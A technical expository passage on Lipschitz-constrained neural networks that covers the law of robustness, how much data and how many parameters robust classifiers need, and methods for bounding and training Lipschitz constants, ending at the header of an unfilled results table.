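Other papers suggest that the difficulty can come from the model family or the amount of data. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) constructs tasks in which a simple classifier can be accurate and withstand random noise, but only a complex classifier can withstand attacks. On these tasks, a designer who searches only simple models would see a conflict between accuracy and robustness even though the data allow both. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), which mostly studies classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, concludes that the hard part is learning robust classifiers that generalise well, and that the amount of training data is important for this.

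## How large the model and the data set must be

If L is at least L₀, the extension theorems guarantee a function that fits every label, but a network with too few parameters (adjustable weights) may be unable to represent it. Fitting n labels takes roughly n parameters, for the same reason that solving n equations takes about n unknowns. Fitting the labels with a small Lipschitz constant can take many more parameters.

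*A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, 2020) considers networks with one hidden layer of k neurons, trained on n random points from a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, each labeled +1 or −1 by coin flip. About n/d neurons are enough to fit such data. The paper conjectures that any network that fits the data has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/k), or √d when k = n/d. Keeping the Lipschitz constant fixed as d grows would then take about n neurons, d times as many as fitting the data alone. The paper's experiments were consistent with this. As d grew, the steepest gradient measured at random inputs stayed roughly constant for k = n and grew roughly in proportion to √d for k = 10n/d.

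Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, then proved a version for a much wider range of models and data. Let σ² be the noise level, which is the mean squared error of the best possible prediction. With high probability over the training data, every function f in a class with p parameters that satisfies

(1/n) Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)² ≤ σ² − γ

also satisfies, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

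Lip(f) ≥ (γ/σ) · √(nd/p).

Here γ is the amount by which the training error falls below the noise level. A network with k neurons in one hidden layer has p ≈ kd parameters, so √(nd/p) is about the conjectured √(n/k). For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, nd is one million. If we ignore the other factors, the Lipschitz constant is at least about 10 for a model with 10,000 parameters and at least about 1 for a model with a million.

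### What the theorem assumes

The first assumption is that the labels are noisy. Suppose the labels in a two-class problem are 1 and −1, and 10% of them are wrong. The best prediction is then 0.8 or −0.8, and its expected squared error is σ² = 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. A network that reproduces every label, including the wrong ones, has a training error of 0, so γ = 0.36. Without noise, the theorem would fail, because a tiny model class could happen to contain a smooth function that matches every label.

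The theorem sets no limit for models whose training loss stays at or above the noise level, so a designer can avoid the need for a large model by choosing a loss budget no lower than nσ². Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training early could have the same effect, and they cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter in support.

The second assumption, isoperimetry, concerns the inputs. It requires that every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant at most L satisfies

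P(|f(x) − E[f]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where E[f] is the average of f over the inputs and c is a constant. In high dimensions, a smooth function is therefore almost constant on almost all inputs. With d = 1,000, c = 1 and L = 1, the function differs from its average by 0.2 or more on fewer than one input in 200 million. With L = 10, the right side exceeds 1, so the inequality rules nothing out.

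Uniform distributions on a sphere and suitably scaled normal distributions satisfy this condition. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions, for example one for each class, if n is large compared with the number of components. If the data lie on a curved surface of lower dimension, the theorem can hold with that dimension in place of d.

The third assumption is that the size of the weights grows at most polynomially with n and d. Otherwise a single weight with enough digits could index a list of all the functions the designer might need, and p = 1 would be enough. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network that avoids the law's size requirement in this way, although it needs a very unusual activation function.

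Networks with one hidden layer and a piecewise-linear activation, such as max(0, t), cannot do this. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves the original conjecture for these networks, up to one logarithmic factor, without restricting the weights. Each neuron in such a network puts a crease in the function. Creases in different places cannot cancel, so a small Lipschitz constant limits the size of each crease.

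### Why a small, smooth model cannot fit the noise

The idea of the proof is easiest to see for an exact fit to random labels of +1 and −1. Leaving out constant factors, it has four steps:

1. Fix one function f before drawing the data. Its average is at least 1 away from one of the two labels. By isoperimetry, the probability that f equals that label at a random input is at most about exp(−d/L²).
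2. About half of the n training points have that label. The points are independent, so their probabilities multiply, and f fits all of them with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. For a class of N functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most N times as large. This is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L², which means that L must be at least about √(nd/log N).
4. A network has infinitely many possible weight settings, but rounding each weight to a fine grid barely changes the outputs. With G grid values per weight, N = G^p and log N = p log G. Because the weights are bounded, log G stays small, and L must be at least about √(nd/p), up to a logarithmic factor.

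For approximate fits, Bubeck and Sellke split each label into its expected value and a noise term. They show that a function's training error can fall below the noise level only if its outputs correlate with the noise terms. A smooth function's outputs vary too little for this to happen by chance, and the same count over all functions completes the proof.

The count also shows that a compressed network is still subject to the law. If only s of the p weights are nonzero, s replaces p in the bound, apart from a factor of log p. Training a large network and then distilling it into a small one can therefore gain only a logarithmic factor.

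### A smooth fit with about nd parameters

The theorem gives a minimum size, and a simple function nearly reaches it. Unless n is enormous compared with d, random points on the sphere are almost certainly at least 1 apart. Bubeck and Sellke place a bump at each training point. One version uses cones:

f(x) = Σ y_i · max(0, 1 − 2‖x − x_i‖).

Each cone has radius 1/2, so the cones do not overlap. The function equals y_i at x_i, and its Lipschitz constant is 2. Storing it takes d coordinates and one label for each training point, for a total of n(d + 1) parameters.

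With fewer parameters, the designer can first project the inputs onto p/n dimensions. This shrinks the distances between points by a factor of about √(nd/p). The cones must be narrower by the same factor, so the Lipschitz constant rises to order √(nd/p), which matches the theorem.

This function only memorises the training data. A new random input is almost certainly at least 1 away from every training point, so its score is 0. Having nd parameters makes a smooth fit possible, but that fit may be useless on new inputs.

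### Estimates for real data sets

Bubeck and Sellke compared nd with the sizes of networks trained to resist attacks, a comparison they call highly speculative. In the MNIST experiments of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke set d to an effective dimension of 15 to 150 instead of the number of pixels, because digit images vary in far fewer ways than arbitrary pixel patterns. With 60,000 training images, nd is then 1 to 10 million. This range is closer to the observed sizes than the 60,000 parameters given by the rule of one parameter per training point.

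Applying the theorem to real models calls for caution. Nobody knows the right effective dimension, and the noise level is a guess based on the few per cent of errors that good models make. The theorem also concerns training error and the Euclidean Lipschitz constant, whereas the experiments measured accuracy on test images attacked with perturbations limited in their largest coordinate.

In "A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry", Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust model for ImageNet, which has 14 million images of about 200,000 values each, needs at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. The robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion, so they suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks were too small. Dividing their estimate by the number of images gives an effective dimension of roughly 700 to 7,000. But they also cited a study that puts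 the effective dimension at about 40, which would lower the requirement to about 560 million parameters, a size that robust networks had already reached.

Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound have since grown to billions of parameters in *LipNeXt* (2026), still below the range of 10 to 100 billion. For CIFAR-10, size no longer looks like the main obstacle. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* roughly estimates the data's effective dimension at about 28, so with 50,000 images, nd is 1.4 million. BRONet, one of the networks in *LipNeXt*'s comparison, has 68 million parameters, far more than nd, but its certified accuracy at a Euclidean ε of 36/255 is only 70.6%. Even if all 3,072 pixel values counted as dimensions, nd would be 154 million, only about twice BRONet's size.

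### Other distributions and losses

Real data may not satisfy isoperimetry. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) proved that for any distribution inside a ball of radius 1, a model that fits below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order γ√(n/p). This bound is lower than the earlier one by a factor of about √d. They suggest that about n parameters may therefore be enough for a smooth fit, and note that models with a million parameters can robustly fit CIFAR-10. However, the weaker lower bound doesn't prove that a small smooth model exists, and the stronger bound still applies to data that satisfy isoperimetry.

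Wu and colleagues also present their result as a proof of the two-layer conjecture for bounded weights. However, the conjecture is stated in terms of neurons, and each neuron has about d parameters, so for k neurons their bound is √(n/(kd)). This falls short of the conjectured √(n/k) by a factor of √d.

The second bound applies to every function, however many parameters it has. Fitting n points in d dimensions below the noise level requires a Lipschitz constant of at least order γ·n^(1/d), because points in the same ball get closer together as n grows. In two dimensions, 10,000 points can be only about 0.01 apart, so fitting noisy labels requires slopes of around 100.

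They call this the "curse of big data" and suggest that using fewer training points may sometimes improve robustness. The effect is small for images, since the factor n^(1/d) is 1.01 for MNIST's 784 pixels and about 3 if the effective dimension is 10. The bound is also no reason to discard data if the designer avoids fitting the noise.

*A direct proof of a unified law of robustness* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) extends the law to classification by proving it for Bregman divergences. These are essentially the losses for which the best prediction is the average label given the input, and they include squared error and cross-entropy. With cross-entropy, the noise level is the loss of a model that outputs the true class probabilities. If 10% of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong, this loss is −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 ≈ 0.33, and the law applies to any network whose mean training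 loss is lower.

For K classes, the general bound is of order γ√(nd/p)/K, up to logarithmic factors, so it weakens as K grows. It applies to the probabilities after softmax. Because softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, the Lipschitz constant of the scores must be at least twice that of the probabilities.

### From training points to new inputs

A designer also needs the model to be robust on inputs it has not seen. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, study how the law relates to worst-case error on new data. Suppose the mean squared training error is σ² − γ. With a Lipschitz bound of L, the worst-case training error for perturbations of size ε is at most (√(σ² − γ) + Lε)². On new data, the expected error is at least σ² even without perturbations. The two worst-case errors therefore differ by at least

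σ² − (√(σ² − γ) + Lε)².

With σ² = 0.36, a training error of 0.09, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the difference is at least 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. A smooth model that fits the noise therefore looks more robust on its training data than it will be in use.

More and colleagues ask whether this difference leads to a new lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Over all Lipschitz functions, the bound is still of order n^(1/d). When they consider only functions with a small worst-case loss, the bound also depends on ε and weakens as ε grows. But Wu and colleagues' bound still applies to those functions, which also fit below the noise level. The weaker bound therefore reflects a limit of the proof method and does not mean that a smaller Lipschitz constant is possible.

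The result covers only squared error, does not involve the number of parameters, p, and comes without experiments. It therefore does not determine how many parameters a network needs to be robust on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between their law and robust generalisation a "fantastic open problem", and much of it remains unsolved.

### Why a smaller Lipschitz constant helps on new data

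The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's mean loss on new inputs and its mean loss on the training points. Bubeck and Sellke's argument also limits this gap from above. For a bounded loss with slope at most 1 and a class with p parameters and Lipschitz constants up to L, the gap is at most of order

L · √(p/(nd)),

up to logarithmic factors, plus a term of order 1/√n that does not depend on L. For a fixed network design and data distribution, the first term is proportional to L/√n. Halving L therefore reduces it as much as collecting four times as much data. The benefit depends on keeping the training loss low.

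The law of robustness follows from this limit. A model whose training error is γ below the noise level has a gap of at least γ, so L√(p/(nd)) must be at least of order γ. This means L ≥ γ√(nd/p), again ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

Adding parameters therefore makes a fit with a small L possible, but weakens the guarantee that this fit carries over to new inputs. At p = nd and L = 1, the bound on the gap is of order 1, which is too large to guarantee anything. At this size, the cone function can memorise any labels.

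For a class that contains every function with Lipschitz constant up to L, Wu and colleagues derive a limit of order L/n^(1/d), which shrinks much more slowly than L/√n as the data set grows. With an effective dimension d of 28, doubling the data lowers the limit by 2.4%, compared with 29% for L/√n.

### How certified accuracy grows with the training set

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert prove that learning a robust classifier can take far more data than learning an accurate one. For 50,000 training examples, their construction has 23 input coordinates. Each of the first 22 is +1 or −1, and each of the about 4.2 million combinations has an arbitrary label. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

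An ordinary classifier can read the label from the sign of the last coordinate and is always right. But a perturbation of size δ can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier has to map each combination to its label. The training set covers at most 1.2% of the combinations, and the classifier does no better than chance on the rest, so its robust accuracy is below 51% on average. A classifier with a full table of labels would always be right, even under any perturbation smaller than 1, but each additional coordinate doubles the size of the table.

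CIFAR-10 has a milder version of this problem. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which its images vary most, leaving about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on the remainder reached about 85% test accuracy. When they added back the 16 strongest directions, the ordinary network reached 86%, but a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 had a certified accuracy of only 35%, compared with 62% on the full images. Much of the information that ordinary networks use is therefore in variations too small for a robust network to use.

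To measure the effect of more data, they trained networks with this Lipschitz bound on subsets of CIFAR-10, making more passes through the smaller subsets to keep the computation equal. Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy at ε = 36/255 by about 5 percentage points. Across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the results followed an S-shaped curve. Certified accuracy starts near chance, rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the training set size, and flattens as it approaches 100%. Longer training on the same data helped much less.

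If the CIFAR-10 trend stayed straight, going from 62% to 90% would take between five and six doublings of the data set, to about 2.4 million images. The curve is flattening, so this estimate is optimistic.

The networks had enough capacity for the training images. Certified accuracy on the full images was 93% on the training set but 62% on the test set. When Prach and Lampert trained without random crops and flips and aimed for larger margins, one network reached almost perfect certified training accuracy even at ε = 1. They expect larger networks to become useful once there is much more data.

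### Generated images

Diffusion models, which learn from existing images to generate new ones, can supply more training data. Prach and Lampert found that the gains continued as they trained on up to a million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10, but eventually diminished when the network stayed the same size. Larger networks also need more data. As *LipNeXt* grew, its clean accuracy kept rising but its certified accuracy fell, and adding generated images remedied this. Brau and colleagues report that such images have raised certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points.

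Some of this gain may come from real images outside the original training set. The best network in Prach and Lampert's comparison reached 78.1% certified accuracy with a million generated images, but its designers filtered those images with a model trained on 940 million other images.

Adversarial training has used even more generated data. Brau and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 model trained on 300 million generated images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Its accuracy was 74% under attacks that limit the largest change to any coordinate, but this accuracy was not certified. Their fitted scaling law levels off at about 90%, and closing the remaining gap would take around 10³⁰ operations, about a billion times as many as the model used.

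## Training a network with a computable bound in place of the true one

The exact method of the earlier section needs one unknown per training point and a constraint for every pair, so designers with large data sets usually train a network instead. No efficient method can compute Lip(f) for every network. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how designers therefore make two changes to the original problem, which minimises the training loss over all functions with Lip(f) ≤ L. The first change keeps only the functions that one network can represent. The second replaces the constraint Lip(f) ≤ L with L̂ ≤ L, where L̂ is a computable bound, meaning a number that can be calculated from the weights and is never below Lip(f).

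Each replacement removes candidates, so the lowest reachable loss cannot fall and may rise. The first raises it little if the network is large enough, although the law of robustness implies that a smooth fit may need far more parameters than an ordinary one. The second excludes networks that have Lip(f) ≤ L but L̂ > L. In the earlier two-point example, suppose L̂ is always twice Lip(f). Setting L = 1 then gives a slope of 0.5 and a loss of 1.125, whereas a slope of 1 would give a loss of 0.5. The trained network still satisfies the true bound, which an L̂ below Lip(f) could not guarantee.

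### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

A ReLU neuron outputs max(0, t), where t is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called the bias. Consider a network that adds up k such neurons without biases:

f(x) = Σ max(0, a_r · x), summed over r = 1, …, k.

At any input, some neurons are active and the others output zero. The gradient is the sum of the vectors a_r for the active neurons, so Lip(f) is the length of the longest sum that any subset of these vectors can produce. With 100 neurons, there are about 10³⁰ subsets. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) uses networks of this form to prove that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it for all networks in polynomial time unless P = NP.

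Later results rule out several ways around this. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that even approximating the constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers, because such an approximation would have to return zero exactly when the network is constant, and recognising constant networks is already hard. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm for deep networks with a single number as input can guarantee an answer within a factor of 22/21, about 5%, unless P = NP.

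Convexity doesn't help with Euclidean distance either. The network above is convex, and Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, prove that, under a standard assumption, the exponent in the running time must grow with the number of input coordinates. However, for the distance that adds up the absolute changes in all coordinates, *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) reports a polynomial-time method for convex ReLU networks.

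All these results are about the worst case. Exact methods can finish on small networks, but training would have to repeat the calculation thousands of times.

### Estimates from below

The simplest stand-in for Lip(f) is the steepest slope at the training points. In *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018) approximate their Lipschitz penalty by the largest gradient of the loss within each batch of training images. They warn that the largest gradient over the training data can be "a gross underestimate" of the Lipschitz constant, because the constant is defined over the whole input space. As an extreme example, the earlier score, 10x clipped to between −1 and 1, has zero slope at the training inputs −1 and 1 but a Lipschitz constant of 10.

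Scaman and Virmaux measured how far such estimates can be from the true Lipschitz constant. They trained networks with 20 neurons per layer on a synthetic function of two variables. With only two inputs, a search over a fine grid gives nearly the true constant.

| Layers | Steepest slope at data points | Grid search | SeqLip | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 21 | 33 |
| 7 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 130 | 295 |
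| 10 | 10.0 | 17.1 | 2,463 | 19,248 |

The slopes at the data points were too low by a factor of up to 1.7. The product bound, explained next, was too high by a factor of 5 for four layers and over 1,000 for ten. The sampled slopes are therefore much more accurate here, but they cannot support a certificate, because dividing a margin by a number that may be too low gives a radius that may be too large.

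### The product bound

If one layer can stretch a change by at most a factor of 3 and the next by at most 2, together they can stretch it by at most 6. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all the layers gives the product bound. ReLU and most other common activation functions have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and biases cancel when two outputs are subtracted, so the bound reduces to the product of the largest singular values of the weight matrices.

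*Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018) uses the power method to compute each layer's largest singular value. The method starts from a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with WᵀWv, which turns v towards the direction that W stretches most. The ratio ‖Wv‖/‖v‖ then approaches the largest singular value. For a convolutional layer, a forward pass followed by a backward pass computes WᵀWv without building the full matrix W. The ratio approaches its limit from below, so stopping too early may make L̂ too low.

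Some networks add the input of a block of layers to the block's output, a design called a residual connection. If the product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds is 0.5, the bound for the block with the connection is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

The product bound can be wrong by any factor. Kuang and colleagues give this two-layer example:

y = max(0, 1000x)

z = max(0, −1000y)

Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000, so the product bound is 1,000,000. But y is never negative, so −1000y is never positive, z is always zero, and the true constant is 0. The second layer is steep only for negative y, which the first layer never produces.

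In trained networks, the product is usually too large for a less extreme reason. It is exact only if the direction that one matrix stretches most comes out of the activations aligned with the direction that the next matrix stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux calculate that when these directions are random and each matrix stretches one direction far more than the others, each layer of activations reduces the true constant by a factor of about π relative to the product. With five matrices and four layers of activations between them, the product is about 100 times too large.

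Their method SeqLip accounts for some of this misalignment by examining neighbouring matrices in pairs. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, it lowered the bound from 36 million to 5.5 million. Even a margin of 10 would give a certified radius of only about 0.000001 with the lower figure. For large networks, SeqLip relies on a greedy search that may miss the maximum, so its result may not be an upper bound.

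### Semidefinite bounds

A ReLU neuron's output never changes by more than its input does, and never in the opposite direction. The product bound uses only the first fact. LipSDP, from Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, uses both. A network with two neurons shows the benefit:

f(x) = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x − 1).

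The first weight matrix has entries 1 and 1, and the second has entries 1 and −1. Each has a largest singular value of √2, so the product bound is 2. The function rises with slope 1 between −1 and 1 and is flat elsewhere, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1.

To prove this without looking at the graph, let u be a change in the input and let p and q be the resulting changes in the two neurons' outputs. Both p and q lie between 0 and u, so p(u − p) ≥ 0 and q(u − q) ≥ 0. Expanding the brackets confirms that

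u² − (p − q)² = 2p(u − p) + 2q(u − q) + (u − p − q)².

No term on the right can be negative, so the output change p − q is at most u, which proves a bound of 1.

LipSDP searches for such proofs automatically. It assigns each neuron a multiplier (here, both are 2) and looks for the smallest L̂ for which the remaining quadratic expression is never negative. This search is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard software can solve.

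LipSDP uses only changes, so it ignores the biases. If both biases in the example are 1, the two neurons cancel and f is zero everywhere, but LipSDP still returns 1. It also returns 1,000,000 for the two-layer example above. Kuang and colleagues prove that for one hidden layer of d ReLU neurons, changing the biases alone can change the true Lipschitz constant from 0 to a value proportional to d.

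Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions, with one multiplier per layer, one per neuron, or an additional one for every pair of neurons. The pairwise version was meant to be the most accurate, but Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) showed in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* that it is invalid. Their counterexample is a two-neuron network that approximates a cosine and has a Lipschitz constant of about 1, yet the pairwise condition holds for any bound above zero. The other two versions are still valid.

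On MNIST networks with five hidden layers, the version with one multiplier per neuron gave tighter bounds than SeqLip and another earlier method. Fazlyab and colleagues also concluded that these bounds almost equal the true constants, because they were close to a supposed lower bound, the largest singular value of the product of the weight matrices. For the two-layer example with a true constant of 0, this value is 1,000,000, so being close to it doesn't prove that a bound is tight.

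The extra accuracy takes time. The calculation took 5 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 neurons and 12 minutes for one of 3,000. Splitting a deep network into blocks and multiplying their bounds is faster but loses some accuracy. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, instead split the large constraint into smaller ones that together are equivalent to it, with no loss of accuracy. Even so, methods based on LipSDP scale much worse than the product bound, according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

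### Training with a penalty

The most direct way to train with any of these stand-ins is to add it to the training loss, multiplied by λ. With the product bound, each update has four steps:

1. Calculate the loss on a batch of training points.
2. Estimate each matrix's largest singular value with the power method and multiply the results to get L̂.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss plus λL̂ with respect to the weights.
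4. Move the weights a small step against this gradient.

The third step is easy because the power method already computes the two vectors it requires. If v is the unit vector that W stretches most and u is the unit vector in the direction of Wv, the gradient of the largest singular value with respect to W is uvᵀ. The penalty therefore shrinks each matrix only in its most stretched direction, while weight decay, the common penalty on the squared size of the weights, shrinks it in every direction.

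CLIP, a method by Bungert, Raab and colleagues (2021), penalises slopes measured between stored pairs of inputs, because limiting every layer separately may restrict the network more than necessary. Before each weight update, it moves both inputs in every pair to raise their ratio of output change to input change, then penalises the largest ratio in the set. The pairs move towards places where the function is steep, often near a class boundary, so they give a better estimate of the Lipschitz constant than fixed data points would. CLIP also adjusts the penalty weight λ, raising it when training accuracy is above a target and lowering it otherwise.

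Bungert and colleagues tested the networks with attacks of Euclidean size 2. On MNIST, with a target of 90%, CLIP reached a clean accuracy of 91.6% and an attack accuracy of 36.2%. Ordinary training gave 89.8% and 25.3%, and weight decay with the same target gave 89.7% and 24.8%. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, CLIP raised attack accuracy from 1.9% to 13.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.9%. Weight decay did better there on images with random noise, at 28.1% compared with 23.3%.

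These attack accuracies are upper limits on the true robust accuracy. CLIP's estimate of Lip(f) can't provide a guarantee, because it is only the largest ratio the search found. A designer could still calculate a product or semidefinite bound for the trained network.

### Projecting the weights after each update

Gouk and colleagues use a hard limit on each layer instead of a penalty. After every gradient step, they check the Lipschitz constant of each weight matrix and bring any matrix that exceeds its limit back within it. A simple way to do this is to multiply the matrix by the limit divided by its largest singular value. With three layers and a target of L = 8, a limit of 2 per layer is enough. A matrix whose largest singular value is 2.5 would then be multiplied by 0.8.

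The network therefore satisfies the product bound throughout training, provided the power method has converged. For ReLU networks, dividing the allowance equally excludes no function that the product bound allows, because multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. For example, if two layers have constants of 4 and 1, halving the first layer's weights and biases and doubling the second layer's weights gives both layers a constant of 2 without changing the function.

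The same approach works for largest-coordinate distance. Each layer's constant is then the largest row sum of absolute weights, which a computer can calculate exactly in one pass.

### Alternating with a semidefinite program

Pauli and colleagues wanted to train with the tighter LipSDP bound. Searching for the weights and multipliers together makes the LipSDP condition nonconvex, so they fix the multipliers, for example at the values that LipSDP finds for a network trained in the ordinary way. The condition is then convex in the weights. They keep two copies of the weights, W and W̄, and repeat three steps:

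1. Use gradient descent to lower the training loss at W, with an added term that pulls W towards W̄.
2. Solve a semidefinite program for a W̄ that satisfies the LipSDP condition and stays close to W.
3. Update a set of multipliers that record the remaining differences between W and W̄, so that the next round pulls the two copies together more strongly.

In one version, the second step also minimises a multiple of L̂². In the other, the designer fixes the bound, and every W̄ satisfies it throughout training. The guarantee applies to W̄, so if training stops before the two copies agree, the designer has to deploy W̄, even though the first step lowered the loss at W.

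The MNIST experiment compared the penalty version with ordinary training and weight decay, using images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels and a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons.

| Training method | Cross-entropy | Test accuracy | L̂ | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.09 | 96.7% | 96.6 | 56 s |
| Weight decay | 0.26 | 90.6% | 9.5 | 57 s |
| Alternating | 0.20 | 96.5% | 8.7 | 2,566 s |

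The alternating method lowered the Lipschitz bound by a factor of 11 with almost no loss of accuracy, while weight decay lost 6 percentage points of accuracy to reach a similar bound. But training with the alternating method took about 45 times as long, and the time needed to solve its semidefinite program grows quickly with network size.

ul Abdeen and colleagues address both limitations, the fixed multipliers and the slow program. Their first method, Lip-Loop, changes variables so that the condition is convex in the transformed weights and the multipliers together, and then alternates in a similar way. The link between the original and transformed weights is still nonconvex, so the procedure may not converge to the best solution. In their MNIST test, it reached a bound of 9.8 with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 13.2 and 96.3% for the method of Pauli and colleagues.

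Their second method, RS-LMI, replaces the large program with a separate condition on each layer, which amounts to the product bound. To save more time, it enforces each condition only on a small random subspace and adds violations to the loss as a penalty. On CIFAR-10, it reached 83% accuracy with a bound of 13.6 in 18 minutes. The method of Leino and colleagues, which trains with the product bound, reached 77% with a bound of 35.5 in 92 minutes. Both bounds are products of layer constants, so the improvement comes from the training and not from a tighter formula.

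ul Abdeen and colleagues say that the bound from random directions holds "with high probability". A designer who needs certainty can compute the layers' largest singular values once after training. On ImageNet, the method trained a network with 18 layers to 63% accuracy, but with a bound of about 65,000. A margin of 10 would then certify a radius of 0.0001, far less than one grey level in a single pixel.

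### Adjusting λ until the bound is met

To reach a chosen L with a penalty, the designer could try many values of λ, but Kuang and colleagues adjust λ during training. Every 200 updates, they apply the rule

λ ← λ · L̂/L.

If L̂ is 20% above the target, λ rises by 20%. If L̂ is below the target, λ falls, and the weights can grow again.

In the two-point example, the best slope for a given λ is 2 − λ. If the target is L = 1 and λ starts at 0.5, the first slope is 1.5, so λ rises to 0.75. The next slopes are 1.25, 1.06 and 1.004, and λ approaches 1. If the target is looser than a perfect fit requires, such as L = 4, λ shrinks towards zero and the constraint has no effect.

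L̂ can be slightly above or below the target during training, so the designer has to keep a network that satisfies the bound. The rule also can't converge to points on the trade-off curve that no penalty weight reaches.

### One network, three bounds

Projection showed that moving a factor from one ReLU layer to another leaves the function unchanged. The same is true for a single neuron, and this can make the product bound much tighter. Take

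f(x) = 0.01 · max(0, 100x₁) + 100 · max(0, 0.01x₂).

The largest singular value is 100 for the first matrix and about 100 for the second, so the product bound is about 10,000. But f equals max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂). Writing it with weights of 1 gives a product bound of √2, which is its true Lipschitz constant.

Kuang and colleagues tested this on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons and a test accuracy of at least 97%. They calculated three bounds for the same function:

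| Method | L̂ | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 26.78 | Not reported |
| Product bound after rescaling the neurons | 21.94 | 31 s |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 min 46 s |

ECLipsE is a faster relative of LipSDP that works through the network layer by layer. Kuang and colleagues expected LipSDP to take several times longer. Rescaling gave 54% of ECLipsE's improvement over the product bound in about a tenth of the time. For a given margin, the ECLipsE bound would still certify a radius 23% larger than the rescaled product bound would. Kuang and colleagues add that the difference almost disappears for some networks, such as those trained with an adaptive optimiser.

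### Why a penalised product bound can tighten

These bounds describe a network after training. When the product bound is part of the objective, training can also reduce the penalty by finding different weights that represent the same function but have a smaller product.

Kuang and colleagues show how this works for networks without activation functions. Suppose two matrices must multiply to the identity, so the true constant is 1. One solution stretches the first coordinate by 10 and then shrinks it by 10, leaving the second coordinate alone. The largest singular value is 10 for the first matrix and 1 for the second, so the product bound is 10. Minimising the product while keeping the function fixed leads to matrices that stretch all directions equally, which makes the bound exactly 1. Their proof covers any number of square matrices.

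For networks with activations, this argument rests on analogy rather than proof. Such networks usually have many more weights than they need, so some changes to the weights may lower the product bound while hardly changing the function. Leino and colleagues had already observed a product bound becoming tight during training. The large gaps in the table from Scaman and Virmaux come from networks trained without a penalty on the bound, so we cannot use them to predict how loose the bound will be for a network trained to keep it small.

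### Replacing ReLU with sines and cosines

A penalty can't easily remove the looseness that comes from inactive neurons and biases. Kuang and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with two outputs, cos v and sin v, where v is the ReLU's input. The point (cos v, sin v) moves around a circle of radius 1 as v changes, and a given small change in v moves it the same distance whatever the value of v. Unlike a ReLU that outputs zero, the neuron therefore always responds to small changes in its input.

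This design also moves the biases into the weights. The sum sin(x) + sin(x + π) is always zero, but a network of ordinary sine neurons with these biases has a product bound of 2. Any weighted sum of shifted sines can instead be written as

A cos x + B sin x.

Here both A and B are zero, so the product bound is zero too. The cancellation is now visible in the weights.

Each neuron also has a trainable scale s and outputs s·cos(v/s) and s·sin(v/s). The scale sets the period of these waves but not how fast the outputs can change, so training can adjust s without affecting the bound. L̂ is the largest singular value of the input matrix multiplied by the largest singular value of each layer's combined matrix (A B).

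### Results at ten bounds

Kuang and colleagues trained this network on MNIST with ten targets for L between 10 and 100, using the rule for adjusting λ. They trained a ReLU network in the same way and compared both with four designs whose layers satisfy the bound by construction (Sandwich, AOL, CPL and SLL). The table gives a running average of the training cross-entropy per image for four of the six networks at five of the ten targets.

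| L | Sandwich | CPL | ReLU with penalty | Sine–cosine with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
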